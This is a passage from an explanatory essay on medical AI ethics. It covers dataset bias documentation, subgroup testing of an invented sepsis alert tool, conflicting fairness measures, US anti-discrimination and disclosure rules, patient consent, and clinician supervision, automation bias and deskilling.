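Looking for bias naturally starts with documentation, because a developer cannot notice a missing group without knowing who is in the data. Alderman and colleagues set out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health datasets that consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who compile datasets, who should describe where the data came from, which groups are present or missing, how many entries are "unknown" or "other", which measuring instruments were used, and who assigned the labels. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test a system, who should name the groups at risk in advance, report performance for each one, and explain how the dataset's limits affect the system.

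Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. They want a developer who cannot meet one to explain why and flag the gap as a possible cause of harm. That seems right for old datasets, whose compilers may never have recorded ethnicity. But like the US model-card rule, the recommendations set no minimum level of performance.

A datasheet is a standard form for this information. Siddik and Pandit (2024), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, extended an existing general form from 18 fields to 55, adding the likelihood of particular kinds of bias, corrections already applied, and legal restrictions. They wanted to test it on real datasets from the sharing sites Kaggle and Hugging Face, but most lacked even the basic information required by older forms. They used hypothetical datasets instead, so it is not yet clear how well the form works in practice.

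Authorised devices are often poorly documented too. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices that the US regulator had authorised by 2023. Only 3.6% of the authorisations reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age.

### Testing each group and finding the cause

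The hospital should choose both the groups and the measures of success before it sees the results. STANDING Together also recommends looking for unexpected differences afterwards, including in combined groups such as young women. But there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a system in use is biased, as *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* points out.

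Small numbers limit what such tests can establish. In the sepsis example, the tool catches 30 of 50 cases in group B, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 46% to 74%. For group A, with 370 of 450 cases caught, the interval is about 79% to 86%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if only five of the 50 patients in group B were over 80, the hospital could learn almost nothing about the tool's sensitivity for them. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that the hospital will find a large difference by chance.

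Next the hospital and the developer need to find the cause. They can count the group B patients in the training data, compare how often each group has the blood tests that the tool uses, and check whether any instrument is less accurate for group B. To test the labels, doctors could review a random sample of group B records without seeing the original diagnosis. If they found many sepsis cases that the hospital had recorded as something else, adding more records with the same faulty labels would not help.

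### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends on the cause:

| Correction | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters | A better measure may be costly to collect |
| Add data | The training data has too few people from a group | It takes time, and it repeats any fault in the labels or instruments |
| Set separate thresholds | The tool ranks patients within a group reasonably well but scores them too low | More false alarms for that group, and possible legal difficulties |
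| Disclose the difference | Clinicians or patients can act on the information | The tool itself is no better |
| Do not use the tool for the group | It is unreliable for them, or nobody knows whether it works | The group gets none of the benefit |

A hospital can introduce separate thresholds quickly, but lowering a threshold can increase false alarms. Suppose the invented hospital lowers the alert threshold for group B until the tool catches 82% of its sepsis cases, the same share as in group A. The tool then flags 41 of the group's 50 patients with sepsis instead of 30. If the false-alarm rate in group B also doubles from 20% to 40%, the tool wrongly flags 380 of the group's 950 patients without sepsis instead of 190.

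The hospital gets about 17 extra false alarms for each extra case flagged, compared with fewer than five per case for the tool as a whole. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. There would be about four more alerts a week. If each one only requires a nurse to spend ten minutes with a patient, the 190 extra false alarms would take about 32 hours a year. Most hospitals would probably accept that to flag 11 more people with a life-threatening condition, although doctors might have recognised some of them anyway. If each alert led automatically to antibiotics, the extra alerts would be much harder to justify.

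All the extra false alarms also fall on group B, whose patients without sepsis would be twice as likely as those in group A to have an unnecessary check. The hospital would have replaced one inequality with another. A better label or more data might avoid this by making the tool more accurate for group B, whereas changing the threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms. The hospital could reasonably use the lower threshold while the developer works on a lasting fix.

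Equal sensitivity is a poor target on its own, because the hospital could also achieve it by making the tool worse for group A. Lowering group A's sensitivity to 60% would miss 100 more patients with sepsis and find no extra cases in group B. Requiring the tool to catch at least 80% of cases in every group would rule this out.

Researchers are still debating whether it is valid to adjust systems with statistical fairness methods. Alderman and colleagues therefore do not endorse these methods, and recommend only that developers who use one report how and why.

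### Why fairness measures conflict

Finding and correcting bias is difficult partly because "fair" has several reasonable definitions. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means the tool flags the same share of each group. Equalised odds means its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in each group. Calibration, in the simple form that applies to alerts, means an alert is equally likely to be correct whatever the patient's group.

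When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet all three. Suppose another invented hospital has 1,000 younger patients, of whom 5% have sepsis, and 1,000 older patients, of whom 10% do. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 100 |
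| Correct alerts | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 190 | 180 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 23% | 26% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 17% | 31% |

The tool fails demographic parity because it flags a larger share of older patients. It also fails calibration because an alert is almost twice as likely to be correct for an older patient. To make alerts equally reliable while still catching 80% of cases in both groups, the developer would have to cut false alarms among younger patients from 190 to 90. The false-alarm rate would then be about 9% for younger patients and 20% for older patients, so the tool would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

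The general reason is the same as for two hospitals with different rates of sepsis: the positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of a group with the disease, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, that value is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *s* and *f* are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool raises no false alarms or detects no true cases. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints for students an article in which Loftus, Russell and colleagues trace the proof of this conflict to two earlier papers. The conflict explained a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the software of discrimination because it violated equalised odds, and its developer replied that it was calibrated.

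This conflict does not apply to the sepsis tool in the running example, because sepsis is equally common in its two groups, at 5%. The tool could mathematically meet all three definitions, but it fails because it is less accurate for group B.

When the measures conflict, the hospital has to decide which error matters most. For sepsis, a missed case is usually much worse than an unnecessary check, which is a reason to put sensitivity first. For a programme with few places, it matters more that people with the same score have the same need, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues concentrated on calibration. Any of these measures can also mislead if the label is wrong, as with the care-management algorithm, which was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

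### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to tools used in clinical decisions. The rule, as given in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), hospitals and insurers covered by the rule must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

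The rule covers paper scoring charts as well as software, but not tools for matters such as scheduling or staffing. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that HHS does not specify how often an organisation must check a tool. A hospital also has no specific duty to identify a tool that uses none of the listed characteristics, even if another input, such as past spending, stands in for race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that tool.

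The 2024 rule's duties on decision tools remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest of the rule still applies, and the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections the court had left in place.

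The other change concerns HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law on discrimination by race, colour or national origin. In July 2026 HHS removed liability under these regulations for practices that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge (2026) reports that HHS made the change without notice and comment, effective immediately. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Its announcement does not mention Section 1557, but the change makes it less certain how firmly HHS would act against a tool that unintentionally disadvantages a racial group, as the care-management algorithm did. A hospital that sets a different threshold for a racial group could also face a claim that it is intentionally treating patients differently by race, so it would need legal advice first.

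### When a system that works unequally may still be used

Few systems work equally well for everyone, so banning the rest would deprive many patients of useful tools. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists several possible responses, including using an unequal system anyway if it benefits every group enough. Judging that means comparing the care each group gets with the tool to the care it would get without it.

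Suppose nurses at the invented hospital would recognise 25 of the 50 sepsis cases in group B early without the tool. If they keep checking patients as before and also respond to the tool's 30 correct alerts, group B will probably be better off, even though group A gains more. Withdrawing the tool would then make the groups more equal but harm both. Now suppose the nurses would have recognised 35 cases without the tool, but with it they check only patients who have an alert. They would find at most 30, and the tool would have made group B's care worse. The tool's sensitivity is the same in both situations, so the hospital cannot decide from that figure alone whether to keep it.

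This argument does not apply when patients compete for a fixed number of places. In the care-management programme, each place that went to a healthier White patient was unavailable to a sicker Black one, so the bias left some people worse off than a fair selection would have. The argument also requires some evidence of benefit for each group. A single validation sample could not provide that evidence for users with the darkest skin in the case of Google's app, and false reassurance might have led them to delay seeing a doctor.

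A medical reason can justify leaving a group out. Researchers at Cambridge built a breast cancer algorithm from the data of almost a million women and excluded men, because the disease is rare in men and behaves differently. Excluding people with dark skin from a skin tool would be harder to defend, because the shortage of images of dark skin results largely from developers' choices about which data to collect.

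Some people will object that the tool widens the gap between groups, even when every group benefits. The objection is serious if group B already has worse care, because the hospital would be adding to an existing injustice. But it seems a better reason to correct the tool quickly than to withhold it from patients it could help. The hospital could set a date by which the developer must improve the tool's sensitivity for group B, track each group's results in the meantime, and tell nurses that the absence of an alert is less reassuring for a patient in group B.

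## Informing patients and asking for consent

The invented hospital may warn its nurses that the sepsis tool is less reliable for group B. Deciding whether to tell patients too is harder, partly because lists of values often put three separate questions under "informed consent". The first is whether a developer may train a system on a patient's records. The second is whether the hospital needs permission to use AI in that patient's care. The third is whether the hospital should at least give notice, which means telling the patient about the AI without offering a chance to refuse.

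A patient can reasonably give different answers to these questions. They may be glad to let researchers use their records but want a doctor to choose their treatment without AI, or the other way round. A single request for "consent to AI" does not establish which uses the patient agreed to.

### The conditions of valid consent

In medical ethics, consent is usually considered valid if the patient has the capacity to decide, receives the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and agrees. An opaque system, whose reasoning nobody can follow, mainly makes the conditions about information and understanding harder to meet.

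In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) set out four things doctors must do for patients to share in decisions. Doctors have to understand the patient's condition and options, rely on evidence they have reason to trust, grasp the benefits and risks, and explain all this clearly enough for the patient to discuss it. Gundersen and Bærøe argue that opaque AI can undermine all four. A doctor who cannot tell why a system classified an X-ray as it did will be unsure of the risks, and may only be able to ask the patient to trust the AI's result.

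Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compares opaque AI with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. Patients would want to know if their doctor had consulted the toy, because the doctor has no reason to think it works. But doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how the trials were designed, and a regulator's approval gives them good reason to trust those drugs. If a hospital has similar evidence about an AI system, a doctor can tell patients how often it is right for people like them, which is much of what they need to know. An accuracy figure seems less satisfactory when the patient has to choose between treatments. A man who asks why he should have surgery for prostate cancer instead of regular check-ups needs reasons that apply to his case, which the figure does not provide.

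A patient's freedom to choose depends more on having an alternative than on how opaque the tool is. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) describe "front-door consent", the long forms that patients must accept to receive any care at a clinic. If the invented hospital runs its sepsis tool on every patient's record regardless, patients who sign such a form are only acknowledging that they were notified. Sepsis also often causes confusion, which can leave patients unable to consent. A hospital that wanted permission would have to ask on admission, before most patients had any reason to think about sepsis.

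### Consent to training on patients' data

Researchers have developed several ways of asking people for the use of their data:

| Model | What the patient agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One named project | Every new project needs a new request |
| Broad consent | A range of future research, within stated limits and with outside oversight | The patient cannot know what the later projects will be |
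| Dynamic consent | Uses that match preferences the patient can keep changing, with notice of each use | It is costly to run and harder for people who rarely go online |
| Meta-consent | A way of being asked, such as every time for companies but only once for universities | Patients set the rules before they know what the requests will be |

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent to spare people requests they don't care about. It suits patients with settled views, but many people have probably never thought about the difference between a company's project and a university's.

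Training an AI system makes withdrawal harder under all four consent models. A hospital can delete a patient's record from a dataset, but it usually cannot remove what a trained model learned from that record without retraining it. The organisers of the Jaume I survey included a recommendation that participants be able to withdraw their data at any time and for any reason. *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round* records that they then added "whenever possible and within reason" because some health systems lack the resources. A consent form should therefore state whether withdrawal affects AI models that have already been trained.

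Experts also disagree about dynamic consent. Seringa and colleagues' panel endorsed it, but the *Table of Excluded Items* from the Jaume I survey lists a similar recommendation as unstable.

Asking every patient for consent can also make the data less representative. Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis tool wants to retrain it on a year of the hospital's records. If 90% of the patients with sepsis in group A agree but only 60% of those in group B do, the developer gets 405 cases from group A and 30 from group B. Group B's share of the cases falls from 10% to 7%, and the tool may get worse for the patients it already serves badly. That risk is a reason to find out why people in group B refuse, and it may favour broad consent with strong oversight over repeated requests, but it does not justify ignoring refusals.

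The best-known dispute over such data began in 2015, when the Royal Free London NHS trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, partial records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust relied on implied consent, which lets staff share records for a patient's own care, as when a family doctor writes to a surgeon. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a later claim on behalf of the patients.

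Streams, the app in the Royal Free case, used a fixed NHS formula and not machine learning, although people often cite the case as a warning about training AI. The problem was that testing an app on the records of 1.6 million people is not part of treating each of them, even if the app later helps some. Similarly, when a hospital sends records to the developer of its sepsis tool, the tool needs a patient's record to assess that patient, but using the record to improve the product is a separate purpose and needs its own justification.

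### Whether doctors must tell patients about AI in their care

Some ethicists think doctors should always disclose their use of AI. Frank Ursin and colleagues write that failing to do so "may amount to a form of deceit". DataEthics.eu's *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* argues for disclosure in serious medical decisions, saying it protects patients from harm, promotes their autonomy and increases trust. Ploug and Holm go further and defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They argue that people may act on rational concerns about where society is heading, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. Patients cannot exercise this right if nobody tells them about the AI.

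The philosopher Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects the claim that doctors must disclose. He considers four arguments for it:

- **Risk.** Medical AI can be biased or fail in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that these risks are either too small to need disclosure or serious enough that someone should deal with them before a doctor uses the system.
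- **Rights.** He considers Ploug and Holm's right too broad. Patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but they have no general right to refuse it. Once ordinary scanners contain AI, honouring refusals could require hospitals to keep a second set of equipment.
- **Relevance to the decision.** Many patients might decide differently if they knew about the AI. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society many might also decide differently if they knew their doctor was gay, and doctors have no duty to tell them that.
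- **Autonomy.** A system may have values built into it, such as a preference for longer life. So do textbooks, and doctors do not list the textbooks that influenced them.

Hatherley's reply about risk is the least convincing, because many risks in medicine fall between trivial and unacceptable. Surgeons, for example, tell patients about complications that no one can eliminate. The sepsis tool poses a similar risk. The hospital may be right to keep using it while the developer improves its sensitivity for group B, but until then those patients face a risk that is neither negligible nor a reason to switch the tool off. Hatherley's conclusion is also narrow. He asks only whether a doctor who says nothing does something wrong, and he considers only systems that support a doctor's decision and do not keep learning after approval. Someone could agree with him and still think that telling patients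 is good practice.

Cohen's position falls between these two. He concludes that under US law doctors are generally not liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. A doctor draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and recent patients without describing any of them, and a court would probably treat AI as one more such influence. He identifies several situations in which a duty is more plausible:

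- The patient asks, and the doctor falsely denies using AI.
- The system is opaque, and the doctor lacks good evidence that it works.
- The AI plays an outsized part in the final decision.
- The hospital adopted the system to cut costs and not to improve care.

On the third of these, Cohen draws on cases in which courts found a breach of consent because someone other than the agreed surgeon had operated. Cohen compares them to a doctor automatically adopting the AI's recommendation, which in effect lets the AI stand in for the doctor. But Cohen is not sure that judges would extend these surgical cases to advice. The law had changed little five years later. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke describes the case law as limited and finds no general duty to disclose. The article presents "proportionate transparency" as perhaps the fairest approach.

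Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues Char and Xu also favour selective disclosure. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces their framework for deciding what to tell patients. The framework covers tools that a person oversees, because autonomous AI is still rare in health care. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

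### Whether disclosure shifts responsibility onto patients

Hatherley also argues that a duty to disclose could harm patients, because hospitals and developers might use it to deflect blame by saying that the patient knew about the AI and went ahead. Spector-Bagdady and London raise a similar worry without rejecting disclosure. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does in surgery, so people may be tempted to use it to excuse a system with weak evidence behind it. They argue that a patient's agreement does not make it acceptable to use a system that a doctor has good reason to believe is faulty.

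This objection is right, and it applies to the sepsis tool. A patient in group B who reads that the tool misses 40% of cases like theirs cannot retrain it or hire more nurses. But the objection is to disclosure that replaces evidence, and a hospital can provide both. It could require every system to pass its evaluation before anyone drafts a notice about it, and state in the notice that patients keep their right to complain and claim compensation. Withholding the notice would not make the hospital more accountable, since patients who do not know about a tool are unlikely to question what it did.

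### The Jaume I survey's votes on consent

The experts in the Jaume I survey did not agree on a general rule. The excluded items include the statements that informed consent to medical AI should always be required, should generally be required, and should generally not be required, as well as the much weaker claim that consent "might not always be necessary". The questionnaire's one other option, that consent should depend on the particular system and situation, was not excluded, so the experts presumably accepted it.

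The experts also seem to have accepted that patients must always know when AI is used and be able to refuse it, a requirement the organisers softened after the vote. This is hard to reconcile with their rejection of a rule to "always" ask for consent. Perhaps they took "informed consent" to mean a formal procedure with a signature, and thought a conversation was enough.

The failed votes are some evidence that experts disagree, but they do not show how deeply, because the third-round questionnaire was flawed. The answer scale for the consent statements listed "somewhat agree" twice and omitted "somewhat disagree". It also ran from agreement to disagreement, while the other scales ran the opposite way, so some experts may have chosen an answer they did not mean. Experts also read, in the introduction to these statements, that earlier medical technologies such as electronic records generally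 had not required consent, which may have influenced their answers.

### What patients want, and how disclosure affects trust

In the recent US surveys that Mello and colleagues cite, 63% of adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about AI in their care, and 60% would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on it. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. These figures are better evidence for notifying patients than for asking their consent, because someone can want to know about a tool without wanting to decide whether it is used.

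Experiments suggest that telling people AI was involved in medical advice can make them trust it less. In two experiments published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed a total of 2,280 participants identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor. In a 2025 study, Duke University researchers asked more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group about replies to patients' messages. The members slightly preferred replies that AI had drafted, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author.

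Hatherley argued that people's known aversion to algorithms might not extend to doctors who use them. The Reis experiments are some evidence that it does, though the participants judged written advice from a stranger and might be more forgiving of a doctor they knew. His other point, that a reaction can be common without being reasonable, still holds.

The experiments also make it doubtful that disclosure increases trust, at least at first. Hospitals still have reason to disclose their use of AI, because patients who later discover that a hospital concealed it may trust the hospital less about everything else. But the results are a reason to word the disclosure carefully. Patients can't tell from "AI helped to write this" how much a doctor was involved, whereas "your doctor checked and approved this" is more informative, provided it is true.

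Doctors may need help deciding what to tell patients about AI. Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI* that many do not know what, if anything, to say.

### Disclosure laws and lawsuits over note-taking

Some US states have passed disclosure laws rather than leave the matter to the courts. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health provider uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional reads and reviews first, and it does not cover administrative matters such as appointments.

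Texas has two broader laws. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's record. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in relation to a service or treatment to disclose this by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

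None of these laws requires the patient's permission, and their coverage doesn't match the risk very well. AB 3030 applies to an unreviewed message about a harmless test result but not to the sepsis tool, which doesn't send messages to patients. A Texas hospital would probably have to disclose the sepsis tool, but it could apparently do so in the paperwork that patients sign on arrival and seldom read.

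In some states, older privacy laws already require permission to record a conversation. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. AI note-takers, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment with such a tool without his knowledge. He also alleged that his notes included a false statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented. Another 2025 lawsuit, in Illinois, accused the company Heartland Dental of letting a phone provider's AI analyse patients' calls without their consent.

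Whatever the outcome of the case, if software adds a standard sentence about consent to every note, that sentence is not evidence that the patient agreed. Staff should record each patient's answer, and auditors should expect to find occasional refusals. If there are none in thousands of consultations, staff might not really be asking.

### Deciding when to ask and when to tell

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose a procedure for hospitals. Staff first check the evidence for a system, the practical obstacles, and the balance of harms and benefits. They then class its use as standard, innovative or experimental. Innovative and experimental uses need approval from a research ethics committee. Finally, staff consider whether patients will deal with the system directly. If so, patients must be able to refuse it.

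Allen and colleagues apply this to Consent-GPT, a proposed language model that would handle the consent conversation with patients before surgery. It could give patients more time for questions, but it might miss signs of confusion or pressure, or steer patients towards a choice. Allen and colleagues class it as innovative. The surgeon would review every conversation at first, and patients could ask for a human instead.

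The final step works less well for other tools. Allen and colleagues class systems that patients do not deal with directly as administrative, and let hospitals use them without asking patients. The sepsis tool fits neither their patient-facing nor their administrative category, because patients never interact with it but it affects their treatment. Okolo and González Amador (2023), in *IAC*, count software that supports clinical decisions as patient-facing. They would have staff inform patients, assess how comfortable they are with the AI, and then seek consent. The sepsis tool could therefore need consent under one scheme and not the other, because the two define "patient-facing" differently.

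It seems better to ask directly about risk, the system's autonomy and the patient's ability to refuse. An interviewee of Kusterbeck puts the first of these simply: "The riskier the AI, the more we want to involve patients". A hospital could take the following steps in order:

1. Check that the system has passed its evaluation. If it has not, use it only in approved research, with consent to take part in that research.
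2. Establish whether a patient can refuse and still get good care. If not, give notice and do not call it consent.
3. If the patient can refuse, ask permission when an error could do serious harm, when the system acts without a person checking it, when it records something private, or when its output depends on what the patient values. Otherwise, notice is enough.
4. Answer truthfully whenever a patient asks about AI.

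For the three examples, this gives:

| | Sepsis tool | AI note-taker | AI that ranks cancer treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Late treatment, or unnecessary tests | Loss of privacy, or an error in the record | A treatment that does not suit the patient |
| Who checks the output | A nurse checks each alert, but nobody checks the tool's silences | The doctor, before signing the notes | The doctor and the patient |
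| Can the patient refuse? | Not practically | Yes, the doctor can write the notes | Yes, the doctor can compare the treatments without it |
| Result | Notice | Permission before each recording | Permission, after a discussion of what the ranking is for |

Spector-Bagdady and London use sepsis alerts as their example of AI that neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of. At the invented hospital, a five-minute conversation with each of the 10,000 patients would take about 830 hours a year, and a patient who refused would lose a safeguard that catches 80% of sepsis cases. A short notice on admission is more sensible. When the tool raises an alert, about six times a day, the nurse can also tell the patient that the software prompted the check. Because the tool can miss cases, the notice should invite patients and relatives to speak up if they feel something is wrong, which is useful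 to everyone and particularly to group B.

The note-taker is less likely to cause serious physical harm, but the case for asking for consent is stronger because patients lose almost nothing by refusing and may say things they would tell only a doctor. Staff should ask before the recording starts, and again at later visits, since someone who agreed during a check-up may not want a recording when discussing a miscarriage.

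The cancer system is the hardest of the three. Rosalind McDougall argued that when IBM's Watson for Oncology ranks treatments by length of life, it builds in a value that the patient did not choose and may not notice. Doctors can discuss the patient's wishes afterwards, but by then the patient is reacting to a list already ordered by someone else's priorities. McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and fears a return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best. Ezio Di Nucci objected that this argument confuses advice with a decision. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Hatherley agrees with Di Nucci, provided the doctor knows which values are built into the system and discusses the options properly.

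The disagreement is partly about how doctors and patients behave. The built-in value does little harm if they freely reorder the list, but McDougall is right to worry if they usually accept the top entry. Suppose the system ranks a treatment with an average survival of 24 months above one with an average of 20 months and far fewer side effects. A patient who has agreed to "the use of AI" still sees the harsher treatment first and may not realise why. The doctor should therefore explain that the system ranks by survival, and ask what matters most to the patient before showing the list.

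## Human supervision of decisions made with AI

A doctor who talks through a ranked list of treatments with a patient is also supervising the system that ranked them, since the doctor can notice a bad recommendation and reject it. Most people who write value frameworks ask for human supervision, but the term can cover very different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
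| A person decides, with advice from the AI | A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas | The marks can sway the radiologist's judgement |
| A person approves each output | A doctor signs every prescription renewal that an AI system recommends | Approval can become a habit |
| A person watches and can intervene | A pump adjusts a patient's insulin while a nurse follows the glucose readings and can take over | The nurse may notice a problem too late |
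| A person audits afterwards | A doctor reviews a tenth of last month's AI prescriptions | Patients have already taken the drugs |

The hypothetical hospital could truthfully say that a human reviews every alert from its sepsis tool, but nobody reviews the 100 sepsis cases the tool misses, which are the tool's most dangerous errors.

### What a supervisor needs

Supervision is mainly an instrumental good, so a signature is worth little if the person signing could not have caught a mistake. A supervisor needs the competence to recognise a bad answer, the time to look for one, and information that did not come from the AI. A nurse who sees only the tool's risk score has nothing to compare it with, whereas a nurse at the bedside may notice that the patient is breathing fast or has become confused. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* describes a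 similar problem with remote monitoring, where clinicians who rely on measurements and computer recommendations find it hard to tell when important context is missing.

Supervisors also need the authority to overrule the system, and their employers must not punish them for doing so. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. Staff who noticed a wrong prediction could therefore have good reason to follow it anyway.

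The EU's AI Act covers several of these conditions. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, hospitals will have to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and developers will have to design the systems so that those people can override them and stay aware of automation bias. The Act sets no minimum time for a check, so a hospital would have to set its own.

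### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should lead them to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each looked. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the grades. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

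The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show exactly how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused. But it seems unlikely that specialists working alone would have misjudged more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

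Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained to evaluate the models' output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered this skill. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. One group received advice without errors, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

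The trial was small, and current models probably make serious errors in far fewer than half of such cases. Both groups had the AI's advice, so the result does not show whether doctors would be better off without it. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a hospital can prevent automation bias with a training course alone.

A hospital could instead ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The first judgement is then independent of the AI, and the hospital can later check how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer. But this takes longer, and it doesn't suit a tool like the invented one, which is meant to alert a nurse to a patient nobody was worried about.

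### Loss of skill

Using an AI system can also make its supervisors less competent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before.

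Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they started using AI. In the three months after they started, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the decline is not just a matter of beginners failing to learn.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and a heavier workload or a change in who came for colonoscopy could explain some of the difference. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the loss of skill is real, it may not matter much on an ordinary day at a centre that always uses the AI. It matters when the AI is unavailable, and when the AI misses an adenoma that a doctor whose skill has declined is also more likely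 to miss.

Regular practice without the AI might preserve the skill. But if the AI helps, patients seen during this practice get a slightly worse examination so that clinicians can better supervise the AI for later patients. Practising on simulations or old recordings would avoid this, provided the skill carries over to real patients.

### Reviewing the sepsis alerts

Even a competent reviewer makes errors, so a hospital should calculate what a review is likely to gain and lose. Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital spends five minutes on each of the 2,300 alerts before deciding whether to call a doctor. That takes 192 hours a year, or about half an hour a day. Suppose also that the nurse rightly dismisses 70% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the correct alerts:

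| | Tool alone | After the nurse's review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 400 | 360 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 570 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 17% | 39% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 80% | 72% |

The review removes 1,330 false alarms but also correct alerts for 40 patients with sepsis, or one for every 33 false alarms. That might be defensible if each false alarm would have led to antibiotics, but probably not if it would only have led to a brief visit from a doctor. In group B, where the tool catches only 60% of cases, the same error rates in the review would reduce that to 54%.

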